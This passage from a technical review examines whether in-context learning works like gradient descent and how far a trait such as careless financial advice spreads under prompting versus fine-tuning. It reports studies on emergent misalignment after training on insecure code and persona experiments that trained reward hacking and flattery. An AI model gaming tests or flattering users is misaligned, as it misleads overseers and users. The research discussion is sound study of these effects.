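Dherin and colleagues went further and described the patches as a form of gradient descent. Suppose the model reads the prompt one token at a time, and write $a_i$ for the MLP's input at the query's position after the first $i$ tokens. Each additional token changes the patch, and so moves the implicit weights from $W_i$ to

$$W_{i+1} = W_i + \frac{W_0\,(a_{i+1}-a_i)\,a_0^{T}}{\lVert a_0\rVert^2}.$$

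This has the form of a gradient step. The learning rate is $1/\lVert a_0\rVert^2$, and the loss is

$$L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{T}W), \qquad \Delta_i = W_0\,(a_i - a_{i+1})\,a_0^{T},$$

where the trace adds up the products of matching entries in $\Delta_i$ and $W$. A token that makes no difference to the MLP's input leaves the weights where they are.

However, Dherin and colleagues themselves note that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way. Suppose a weight moves from 1 to 5 and then to −2, for whatever reason. This can be described as gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, first on the loss $-4W$ and then on the loss $7W$, because we can choose each loss to have the slope that produces the observed step. In ordinary training, the loss is chosen before the steps are taken, and the steps usually shrink as the error does. The losses here are linear, with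 no minimum, and they change with every token and every query.

The description also fits a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, and a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in sequence and learns poorly from prompts. Dherin and colleagues compared transformers and recurrent networks on regression. The transformer's successive updates shrank toward zero as it read more examples, while the recurrent network's never settled. The theorem guarantees only that the updates exist, and how well a model learns from its prompt depends on what those updates are.

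Goldwaser and colleagues derive the same kind of loss for the newer designs and say that their weight changes "are not merely algebraic rearrangements". But they too construct the loss from the activations that the prompt produces, so the earlier remark also applies to their version. The connection is more substantial for linear attention on regression problems, where Dherin and colleagues show that suitable weights recover one ordinary gradient step on the squared error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

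Their stronger evidence for general attention comes from an experiment on a one-layer transformer already trained on linear regression with two-number inputs. They gave it the same examples in two ways. In one, they put the examples in the prompt and computed the token-patch for a test query. In the other, they trained the MLP matrix on the examples one at a time, with a carefully chosen learning rate. The error on the test query fell in much the same way under both methods, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions.

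No theorem guarantees that the two point the same way, so this is evidence that the patch resembles training on that task. It is weaker evidence about generalization, because each patch was computed for the same query on which the error was measured, whereas the trained matrix had to work for every query. Also, a few examples are enough to determine the right answer in regression, so any two good learners will approach it, but the sixteen careless answers don't determine the answer to the scuba question.

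### Prompts that fixed weights can hold

The token-patch changes from query to query because the shares in softmax attention do. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, show that in each attention head, the stored keys and values of a prompt act exactly like a weight update whose step sizes depend on the query. With linear attention, this dependence disappears. The demonstrations contribute

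$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\Big)\,q$$

to a query vector $q$, and the matrix in brackets is the same for every query.

In the regression example with values −2 and −4 and keys 1 and 2, this matrix is the single number $(-2)\times 1 + (-4)\times 2 = -10$. After scaling by 0.1, it gives −3.0 for the query 3 and −1.0 for the query 1, so anyone who stores the −10 can discard the examples. Softmax attention on the same numbers gives about −3.91 for the query 3 and −3.46 for the query 1, before scaling. Multiplying the query by a stored number would reproduce these results only if that number were about −1.30 for the query 3 and −3.46 for the query 1.

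Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, used this property to store whole prompts. Linearized attention, a broader family than linear attention, replaces the exponential in softmax with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ turns a vector into a list of features. It may still divide by a total. Their method runs the model on the demonstrations once. In each layer, it saves the sum of the products $\phi(k_j)v_j^T$ as a new bias term and saves a second term for the total in the denominator. The model then adds these terms to the sums it computes from later text, so the user can delete the demonstrations.

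The result is exact for every later input under two main conditions. Each token must attend only to earlier tokens, so that the question can't alter the demonstrations' keys and values, and the model must encode relative rather than absolute positions. The new bias terms are necessary because, as Chen and colleagues show, changing the existing key and value matrices isn't enough in general. An input of zeros adds nothing to the key-value sum whatever those matrices contain, but the sum must still include the demonstrations' contribution.

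They tested the method on strings of letters. In each string, each of five special letters was always followed by whichever letter had followed it the first time, and the model had to work out these pairs from the text so far. A twelve-layer model with linear attention was right 99.95% of the time with the prompt, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% with the stored biases and no prompt.

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, uses softmax attention, so the conversion is only approximate for it. Removing the prompt changed the model's output scores by 16.56%, and adding the biases reduced the discrepancy to 9.17%. In one example, the prompt stated that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and the user's text continued "He is the CEO of". With the stored biases, the model wrote "Microsoft", as it did with the prompt, but without either the prompt or the biases it named a cryptocurrency exchange.

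Dherin and colleagues prove that MLP weights can absorb a prompt exactly even where attention weights can't, and they present this as a "theoretical counterpoint" to Chen and colleagues. However, their token-patch works for only one input, while Chen and colleagues wanted a single change that works for all inputs. Dherin and colleagues recognize this difference and suggest that in general no single fixed update can represent a prompt exactly.

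Of these results, exact conversion comes closest to equal generalization, because the converted model responds to every question just as the prompted model does. But Chen and colleagues obtained the new terms by adding up keys and values, with no training. Their proof doesn't imply that gradient descent on the sixteen careless answers would produce the same terms, or weights that generalize the same way.

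### One patch for many queries

For ordinary attention, one can still look for the single weight change that comes closest to the prompt's effect over many queries. Dherin and colleagues call it a *thought patch*. They choose a set of calibration queries, with activations $a_k$ and prompt effects $\delta_k$, and find the matrix $\Delta$ that minimizes the total squared error $\sum_k\lVert \Delta a_k - W\delta_k\rVert^2$. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, give the solution as

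$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_k W\delta_k\,a_k^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_k a_k a_k^{T}\Big)^{-1},$$

provided that the calibration activations point in enough different directions for the inverse to exist.

Take the savings and scuba questions again, and add a third question with the activation (0, 1), on which the prompt has no effect. The formula gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.835, −0.22). The table shows how much each method changes the second number of the activation:

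| Query | Prompt | Token-patch for savings | Thought patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.835 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.22 |

The thought patch has the smallest total squared error of any single matrix, but it isn't exact for any of the three questions. It weakens the effect on savings, still exaggerates the effect on scuba diving, and introduces an effect on the third question where the prompt had none.

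Dherin and colleagues tested thought patches only on linear regression, in a one-layer transformer. They calibrated the patch on 1 to 100 queries and tested it on 100 new ones. With few calibration queries, the patch fitted them much better than the new ones. With more, the gap narrowed and the patched model's outputs approached those of the prompted model. This is encouraging, but each input was only two numbers, a tiny space compared with the questions people ask a language model.

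Mazzawi and colleagues applied the method to the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, mostly using prompts that contained instructions rather than demonstrations. Besides the thought patch, they added a "thought vector", the average of the prompt's effects over the calibration examples. This average estimates the part of the effect that is the same for every input, which Gröger and colleagues call the shared component.

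On some tasks, the patched model did as well without the instruction as the original model did with it. Ten examples were enough for it to multiply or add three single-digit numbers without a mistake. The model could already do these tasks, so the patch only had to indicate which one to do. The patched model scored lower than the original model with the instruction on translating single French words (92.7% versus 97.4%) and on naming a country's capital (47.6% versus 79.0%).

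They also stored new information: made-up dictionaries that pair keys with values. They built each patch using questions with certain wordings, such as "the value of [key] is", and tested it on the same wordings and on others, such as "what value corresponds to [key]".

| Dictionary entries | Patch, same wordings | Patch, other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
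| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

A patch that worked for 91% of the questions in one form worked for fewer than half when the same questions were reworded. With the dictionary in the prompt, the original model scored 100% at every size on the first set of wordings, but Mazzawi and colleagues give no score for it on the other wordings, so some of the drop may be due to harder questions. They attribute the drop to overfitting and think that better regularization (a penalty on large weight changes) could help. The drop occurred even though they had fitted the patches directly to the prompted model's activations, which ordinary fine-tuning does not use.

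## What the theories predict about how far a trait spreads

A token-patch reproduces a prompt's effect on only one query. To predict how far a trait spreads, a theory must also predict how the same examples affect other queries. In both gradient descent and attention, a kernel determines this effect, but the two kernels come from different parts of the model.

### From one example to another question

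Let $f(x)$ be a score for how strongly the model leans toward a careless answer to question $x$, for instance the log-probability of a careless answer minus that of a careful one. Fine-tuning on careless financial answers moves this score toward a target $y_i$ on each training question $x_i$. Write $\theta$ for all the model's weights. If the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\sum_{i}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i),$$

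where $\nabla f(x_i)$ lists how much the score for $x_i$ would change with each weight. The step also changes the scores for other questions. If the step is small, the change for a question $x$ is each weight's change multiplied by that weight's effect on $f(x)$, added up over all the weights:

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\sum_{i}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,K(x_i,x),\qquad K(x_i,x)=\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

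Each example contributes its error times a kernel, here the *neural tangent kernel*, which is large when the weights that affect one score also affect the other in the same direction. In the one-weight example, the gradient of $Wx$ with respect to $W$ is $x$, so the kernel between the inputs 2 and 1 is $2 \times 1 = 2$. The formula gives the same change of 1.2 as before.

The attention layer of von Oswald and colleagues sums terms of the same form, but its kernel is the match between query and key vectors. That match depends on the activations the examples produce, whereas the neural tangent kernel depends on how the answer responds to changes in the weights, so the two kernels need not be equal.

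Breadth after one step is the change on an unrelated question $u$ divided by the change on a question $t$ in the taught domain. With $e_i$ for the error on example $i$,

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,K(x_i,u)}{\sum_i e_i\,K(x_i,t)}.$$

The learning rate cancels, and so does any constant factor in the kernel. (This is breadth in scores. The rate of careless answers rises with the score along a curve, so breadth in rates can still differ if the two methods differ in strength.)

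### The same rule with different kernels

An invented example shows how much the kernel matters. Describe each question by three features: whether it is about finance, whether it is about medicine, and a feature of size $s$ that all requests for advice share. A financial question is then $(1, 0, s)$ and a medical one $(0, 1, s)$. If the kernel is the dot product, it is $1+s^2$ between two financial questions and $s^2$ between a financial and a medical one, so

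$$\text{breadth}=\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

This is 0.8 when $s$ is 2 and 0.2 when $s$ is 0.5. Suppose that fine-tuning has a kernel with $s=2$ and attention has one with $s=0.5$. Fine-tuning then spreads carelessness four times as far, even though both methods take one gradient step on the same sixteen answers. If the values were swapped, the prompt would spread it further.

Equal breadth therefore requires the same kernel up to scale, at least on the questions being compared. It also requires the same loss, starting point and amount of learning.

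The loss determines how much each example counts. Suppose one training answer recommends dropping health insurance to save money and has a kernel of 0.6 with a medical question. Another recommends a volatile stock and has a kernel of 0.2 with the same question. Both have a kernel of 1 with the financial test question. If the examples count equally, breadth is 0.4. Under the exponential loss of Zhang and Cao, the worse-fitted example could receive 88% of the weight. If that were the insurance example, breadth would be 0.55.

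The starting point matters because each error is the distance from the model's current answer to the target. A model that already recommends dropping health insurance has no error on that example, so it learns only from the stock example, and breadth is 0.2.

Breadth can also change during training. For example, two financial questions might start with a score of 0 and have a target of 1. The first has a kernel of 4 with itself and 2 with a medical question. The second has a kernel of 1 with itself and 0 with the other two questions. After one small step, the scores of the first financial, second financial and medical questions have risen in proportion to 4, 1 and 2. Breadth, the medical rise divided by the average financial rise, is then 2/2.5, or 0.8. Once the model has fully learned both financial questions, the medical score is 0.5 and breadth has fallen to 0.5. This is another reason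 to compare the two methods at equal strength.

For softmax attention, the rule of Dragutinović and colleagues predicts a breadth of one when every example has the same answer. The rule weights each example by a Gaussian kernel that fades quickly with distance, which by itself suggests a narrow spread. If the features above are scaled to length one, with $s=2$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the kernel between a financial and a medical question is only 0.14 of its value between two financial ones. But the rule also divides by the sum of the kernel over all the examples. When every answer is "careless", this division cancels the effect of distance, and the prediction is the same for every query.

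In a language model, attention can also go to the rest of the prompt, including the question itself, so the cancellation is only partial. Suppose each demonstration has a raw weight of 1 for a financial query and 0.14 for a medical one, and the rest of the prompt has a total weight of 4. One demonstration then gets 20% of the attention on the financial query and about 3% on the medical one, for a breadth of about 0.16. Sixteen demonstrations together get 80% and about 35%, for a breadth of about 0.44. So even a single softmax head with a fixed kernel can spread a trait further as the number of demonstrations grows.

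### Kernels in real fine-tuning

The formula for fine-tuning holds exactly only for very small steps. It describes a whole training run only if the score changes almost linearly with the weights and if the gradients, and hence the kernel, stay nearly the same throughout. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested both conditions by training RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Predictions from the kernel alone came close to those of fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and fine-tuning consistently met both conditions on 8 of those 12.

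Malladi and colleagues set a lenient threshold for the first condition: the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The tasks that failed included sorting questions by type with only a colon as the prompt. To explain this, they prove that, in very wide networks, the kernel describes fine-tuning when the task is so similar to pretraining that the model has little left to learn. A careful chat model fine-tuned to give careless advice starts with large errors, so it may not meet this condition.

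*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) makes the approximation more reliable by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights. It proves a limit on how much the fine-tuned model can then differ from its linear approximation, and tests the idea with LoRA. Too strong a penalty can stop the model from learning the task well. Without a penalty the kernel changes, but *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that its "directional structure" stays remarkably stable in language models. Breadth depends on this structure, because a change in the kernel's overall size cancels out.

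The choice of optimizer also changes the kernel. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Early in training, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, using little more than the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues derived the kernel for this case:

$$K_{\text{sign}}(x_i,x)=\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f(x_i)\big)\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

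In the invented example, a step on a financial question then moves the first and third weights by equal amounts and leaves the second unchanged, in the pattern $(1, 0, 1)$. Breadth becomes $s/(1+s)$, which is 0.67 instead of 0.8 when $s$ is 2, and 0.33 instead of 0.2 when $s$ is 0.5. So two developers who fine-tune the same model on the same answers can get different breadths, and a prompt cannot match both. LoRA should make less difference, because Malladi and colleagues proved that, with plain gradient descent and a high enough rank, it leaves the kernel nearly unchanged.

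Larger models show some evidence of a shared feature like $s$. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of code examples with those of harmful answers on other subjects, in two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 60% of the time for one model and 87% for the other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured a product of gradients like the one above before a 14-billion-weight model had trained at all. The product predicted which unrelated questions would later move most toward harmful answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. However, a first step on ordinary chat data pushed the model in the harmful direction slightly more than insecure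 code did, so much of the prediction reflects how easily each question moves, whatever the training data.

### How pretraining sets the prompt's kernel

The kernel that attention uses on a prompt is itself a product of pretraining. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, worked out what this implies for linear regression. They trained a simplified linear attention layer on tasks whose true weights varied more in some directions than in others, and then tested it on tasks with a different pattern of variation. Apart from one extra term, the layer's prediction is

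$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\;x_i^{T}\,\Gamma\,x,$$

where pretraining fits the matrix $\Gamma$. This is a preconditioned step, with $x_i^T\Gamma x$ as its kernel.

They derived an exact formula for the test error when the inputs have many dimensions. Part of the error depends on the match between the two sets of tasks:

$$\text{misalignment error}=\frac{1}{d}\operatorname{trace}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K}\big).$$

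Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and the matrix $C_{\text{test}}$ records how much the test tasks vary in each direction. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ depends on the pretraining tasks, the prompt length and the noise. It is largest in the directions where the pretraining tasks varied least, so the layer generalizes worst along those directions. In a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLPs, this quantity had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors on different sets of test tasks.

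Pretraining on more distinct tasks could increase the error on test tasks that varied mainly in directions neglected in pretraining. When the number of distinct pretraining tasks was small, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks used could work better than drawing them from the test distribution.

Letey and colleagues measured prediction error, not the spread of a trait, but the same matrix $\Gamma$ would also affect breadth. If $s$ is 1 in the invented example, an ordinary gradient step has a breadth of 0.5. Suppose the model has read a lot of text in which writers who were careless about one subject were careless about others too, and that this made $\Gamma$ four times as large for the shared feature as for the other two. The kernel is then 5 within finance and 4 between finance and medicine, so breadth is 4/5, or 0.8. Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights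 and may reflect the same regularity, but through its gradients rather than through $\Gamma$. That gives some reason to expect similar breadth but doesn't guarantee it.

### Learning as inference about the writer

Another theory does without gradient steps. It treats the examples as evidence about how the text came to be written. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that each pretraining document has a hidden *concept* that shapes all of it. In a short biography, for instance, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt that lists famous people with their nationalities prompts the same inference, and the model averages over the concepts that remain plausible:

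$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c} p(\text{answer}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt}).$$

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves that the probability of the true concept approaches one as the number of examples grows, if each example carries enough information to distinguish that concept from all the others. This information must outweigh the confusion caused by joining unrelated examples, which creates transitions that are rare in ordinary text. A biography, for instance, rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. When some concepts are too alike to meet this condition, the predictions still improve as the examples get longer, because such concepts produce nearly the same text.

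This second guarantee applies only to new questions of the same kind as the examples. Two concepts that agree about money can disagree completely about medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before reading any demonstrations the model gives a probability of 0.01 to a careless writer. Of this, 80% belongs to a writer who is careless everywhere and 20% to one who is careless only about money. Each careless financial answer is ten times as likely from either of these writers as from a careful one. After two demonstrations, the relative weights of "careless everywhere", "careless about money" and "careful" are

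$$0.008\times 100=0.8,\qquad 0.002\times 100=0.2,\qquad 0.99.$$

Dividing by their total of 1.99 gives a probability of about 0.40 that the writer is careless on other subjects.

| Demonstrations | Careless about money | Careless on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Strength rises from 1% to 99%, while breadth stays at 0.8. More financial examples can't distinguish the two kinds of careless writer, because both are equally likely to produce them, but an example from another subject can. If the prompt has three careless financial answers and one careful medical answer, and a writer who is careless everywhere is one-tenth as likely as the other two kinds to give that medical answer, the probabilities become 0.74 for money and 0.21 for other subjects. Breadth falls to about 0.29.

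The inference can only identify kinds of writer that the model learned in training. When Xie, Liang and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial documents built from five concepts, the models learned from prompts based on those concepts but failed on prompts based on five new ones. Similarly, a model whose training data included no generally careless writers could not infer one from sixteen bad answers about savings.

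The Bayesian and kernel accounts can agree exactly. Suppose a writer's carelessness about finance and about medicine each combine a shared general part with a part specific to that domain, and all three parts vary independently. If the general part has four times the variance of each specific part, someone who learns how careless a writer is about finance should expect 4/5 as much carelessness about medicine. This matches the breadth of 0.8 that the dot-product kernel gave for $s=2$. The kernel in effect encodes a belief about how closely carelessness in one domain is correlated with carelessness in another.

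Inference about the writer also predicts similar breadth for the two methods. Nadaf describes an "inference" account of fine-tuning, in which the model also uses training examples as evidence to revise its estimate of who produced them. If fine-tuning starts from the same beliefs, thousands of careless answers will bring the probability of carelessness about money very close to one, but the ratio of general to money-only carelessness will stay at 4 to 1, so breadth will again be 0.8.

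On this account, the two methods differ in how far the trait spreads only if one of them ties the trait more closely to its context. A prompt might do this by making it plausible that the careless answers belong to that one exchange, perhaps as quotations or as part of a game. Suppose that, for a prompt, only 40% of the initial probability of carelessness is for general carelessness, and the other 60% is for carelessness confined to exchanges like the one shown. Breadth is then 0.4, however many financial demonstrations the prompt contains. In ordinary fine-tuning, each training question looks just like a question from a later user, so there is less distinctive context for the model to tie the carelessness to.

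Real models probably don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. A Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example, because any change it can expect should already be included. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from other researchers that language models violate this requirement, called the martingale property. The constant breadth in the table is therefore an idealization, even if the model infers something about the writer.

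### A persona shared across contexts

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of what ties a trait to its context. A *persona* is the character that a model adopts in its answers. They hypothesize that a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without other instructions, and that this persona also influences its answers when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) calls for another character. Fine-tuning under a system prompt that evokes something close to the default should change this shared persona, so the new behavior will appear in other contexts too. If the prompt evokes a very different character, training should mostly change a persona local to that context, and the behavior should stay there.

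One of their experiments shows that a prompt only partly overrides the default. They trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to comply with harmful requests. Adding a system prompt with instructions to refuse such requests cut its compliance from 100% to 26%, but the original model complied with none. A malicious system prompt raised the original model's compliance only to 76%.

To test the main prediction, Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviors. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and *reward hacking* (here, writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). They measured *narrowness*, the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Breadth, by contrast, is a ratio and concerns spread between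 subjects rather than between system prompts.

Before fine-tuning, they ran each base model on 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and measured how far its average activations were from those under the default prompt. Greater distance correlated with narrower behavior after training, at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four behaviors.

They then changed the distance directly by training a model to answer web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it reward hacking under that prompt, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations they tried, but by varying amounts. For goblins under the same prompt, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Because the web texts had nothing to do with the behaviors, this is better evidence than the correlations that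 distance plays a causal role.

Preserving the default persona, by contrast, reduced the spread. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and added a penalty for changing its answers under the default prompt. Without the penalty, the model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under others. With it, the rates were 61% and 4.5%. The trait was just as strong under the training prompt, so weak learning can't explain why it spread less.

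This extends the Bayesian account by suggesting why the same examples might spread a trait further in one context than in another, and by providing a distance that predicts in which contexts the trait will spread further. Zhao and colleagues caution that the distance ranks contexts by narrowness and doesn't give a calibrated estimate of how far a behavior will spread. They tested only fixed system prompts and leave open whether the result extends to contexts that a conversation or document creates implicitly.

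Demonstrations create a context of that implicit kind. If the hypothesis extends to them, fine-tuning on careless answers without a system prompt would alter the default persona, while sixteen careless answers in a prompt would evoke a local persona and leave the default unchanged. But the hypothesis doesn't predict how careless that local persona would be if the next question in the same prompt were about a painkiller instead of savings.

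## Tests of the gradient descent account in pretrained language models

If the strong correspondence held, demonstrations would affect a pretrained model exactly as fine-tuning on them does, so differences between kernels would be irrelevant. Dai and colleagues made the strongest case for this claim, using an algebraic identity and measurements on two language models.

### Attention written as a weight update

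After gradient descent, a linear layer's output equals its original output plus linear attention over the training examples. The error signals (each example's error multiplied by minus the learning rate) are the values, the training inputs are the keys, and the new input is the query. This is the *dual form* of the trained layer. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction uses the same equality.

Dai and colleagues applied the same identity in reverse. They dropped the softmax from an attention head and split its output into a part from the question's own tokens and a part from the demonstration tokens $x'_i$:

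$$W_{\text{zero}}\,q+\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^T q=(W_{\text{zero}}+\Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q.$$

$W_V$ and $W_K$ are the head's value and key matrices, $q$ is the query vector, and $W_{\text{zero}}$ is the matrix that the question's own tokens contribute. On this reading, the demonstrations update $W_{\text{zero}}$, and the value vectors $W_Vx'_i$, which Dai and colleagues call "meta-gradients", take the place of the error signals.

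The algebra is correct for any value matrix, including a random one. In the hand-built layer of von Oswald and colleagues, the value matrix computes each example's error. For a pretrained model, the derivation does not require the value vectors to be errors or the update to reduce any loss, so the case for the gradient descent account depends on the measurements.

### Four similarity scores

Dai and colleagues tested GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They gave each model up to 32 demonstrations. For comparison, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, taking one step on each demonstration in the order used in the prompt.

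They calculated four scores:

- **Recall of corrected answers.** They took the questions that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right, and counted how many the prompted model also got right. The average was 85.6% for the smaller model and 89.4% for the larger.
- **Change in attention output.** At the last token of each question, they measured how demonstrations and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer. They compared the two changes by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.186 and 0.225, against about zero for random changes.
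- **Attention to the question.** They compared the raw match scores between the last token and the question's other tokens. The prompted model's scores had a cosine of 0.338 with the original model's and 0.442 with the fine-tuned model's. For the larger model, the figures were 0.355 and 0.434.
- **Attention to the examples.** A fine-tuned model has no demonstrations to attend to, so they stored the query vectors computed during training and multiplied them by the new question's query vector. The resulting ranking of training tokens had a rank correlation of 0.193 with the prompted model's attention to the same tokens, and 0.214 for the larger model.

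The recall looks high partly because the prompted models were much more accurate than the fine-tuned ones. On one set of film reviews, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while demonstrations raised it to 92.7%. A model that gets nearly everything right will also get most of the answers that fine-tuning corrects. Recall on this task was 91.8%, slightly below the prompted model's overall accuracy. The score also does not count the many questions that only the prompted model got right.

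The other three scores are above chance but low. A cosine of 0.2 means that only 4% of one change's squared length lies in the direction of the other.

Dai and colleagues also added momentum to attention, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent, a common improvement that averages recent gradients. In models trained from scratch, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But adding momentum also gives recent tokens more weight, which could help whether or not attention performs gradient descent.

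### Similarity without learning

Deutch and colleagues found that the score for attention outputs can be well above zero even when the two changes have nothing in common. This happens because Dai and colleagues rescaled each output to length one before subtracting.

For example, let the output without demonstrations be $z=(1,0,0)$. Suppose the prompt adds $(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0,0,\sqrt3)$. These changes are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Both new outputs have length 2, because $1+3=4$. After rescaling, the changes become

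$$\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0\big)-(1,0,0)=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0\big),\qquad \big(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)-(1,0,0)=\big(-\tfrac12,0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

Both vectors have length one, so their cosine equals their dot product, $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. Rescaling shrinks the original component in both outputs, and this shared shrinkage registers in the score as agreement. Deutch and colleagues derive the same value for random changes of this size, since random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the random changes are only as long as $z$ itself, the score is still about 0.15. The published averages of 0.186 and 0.225 fall between these two values.

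Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102. Deutch and colleagues also corrected the score that compares attention to the question. Their version uses changes in attention instead of the raw values, since neither method alters most of those values.

They then calculated the corrected scores for models that had never been trained. Such a model can't learn from its prompt, so any similarity must have another source. These are the averages over the five tasks they used for this comparison:

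| Model | Change in attention output | Change in attention to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random layers, pretrained embeddings | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Entirely random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Pretraining did not increase the similarity for attention outputs. For attention to the question, the pretrained model scored higher on average, though not on every task. Deutch and colleagues say that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, but this is true only for attention outputs.

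When an untrained model gets the same score as the pretrained model, the score no longer supports the strong correspondence, but it doesn't refute it. The pretrained model's low score is stronger evidence against the correspondence, because two equivalent procedures should change the activations in the same way. Deutch and colleagues note that a low score could still be compatible with gradient descent, because the scores are based on the assumption that every layer carries out its own part of it, and a model might do so in only some layers.

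### Information from later layers

A structural difference also gives reason to doubt the strong correspondence. When a model processes a prompt, each layer's output depends only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer's weights also depends on later layers, because the error at the output passes back through them. Deutch and colleagues call this difference *layer causality*.

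A network with two weights is enough to see it. Let it predict $w_2w_1x$, with $w_1=1$, and train it on the input 1 with the answer 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for $w_1$ is

$$(w_2w_1x-y)\,w_2x.$$

If $w_2$ is 2, the gradient with respect to $w_1$ is $(2-6)\times2=-8$, so gradient descent raises $w_1$. If $w_2$ is −2, the gradient is $(-2-6)\times(-2)=16$, so gradient descent lowers $w_1$. In a forward pass, the first layer finishes its computation before the network uses $w_2$.

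Pretraining adjusts all the layers together, so an early layer's weights might already reflect how later layers will use its output. That would give the early layer a fixed approximation of the missing information, but it still wouldn't have the error that fine-tuning computes from the model's final answer to each example.

Deutch and colleagues tested a form of gradient descent that respects layer causality. The method sends each layer's output directly to the model's final prediction step to get an early guess at the next token, then uses the error in that guess to update only that layer's weights. On the 1.3-billion-weight model, average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention to the question, but both scores fell on the news classification task.

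An average of 0.167 is still low. On two of the five tasks with untrained baselines, the model with random layers and pretrained embeddings had scored slightly higher under ordinary gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues did not search for better settings, but they think the low scores more likely come from a problem with the strong correspondence itself. Their variant still assumes that every layer follows a gradient to improve its own prediction of the next token. It also differentiates through the softmax, which they doubt a single attention layer could do. The increase may simply be due to the variant producing larger gradients than ordinary training.

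### Some weights, or pretrained weights?

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi) separates two claims that earlier work often treated as one. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so for any well-defined task. Proofs with hand-built weights establish only the first claim.

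They argue that these hand-built weights do not resemble real ones. LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, represents each token by 4,096 numbers. If the input and the answer each take up 4,096 numbers, the key matrix of von Oswald and colleagues has 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 nonzero entries, so more than 99.99% of its entries are zero. In LLaMa-7B, a far smaller share of the entries was close to zero.

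This is a weak argument, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. The two matrices

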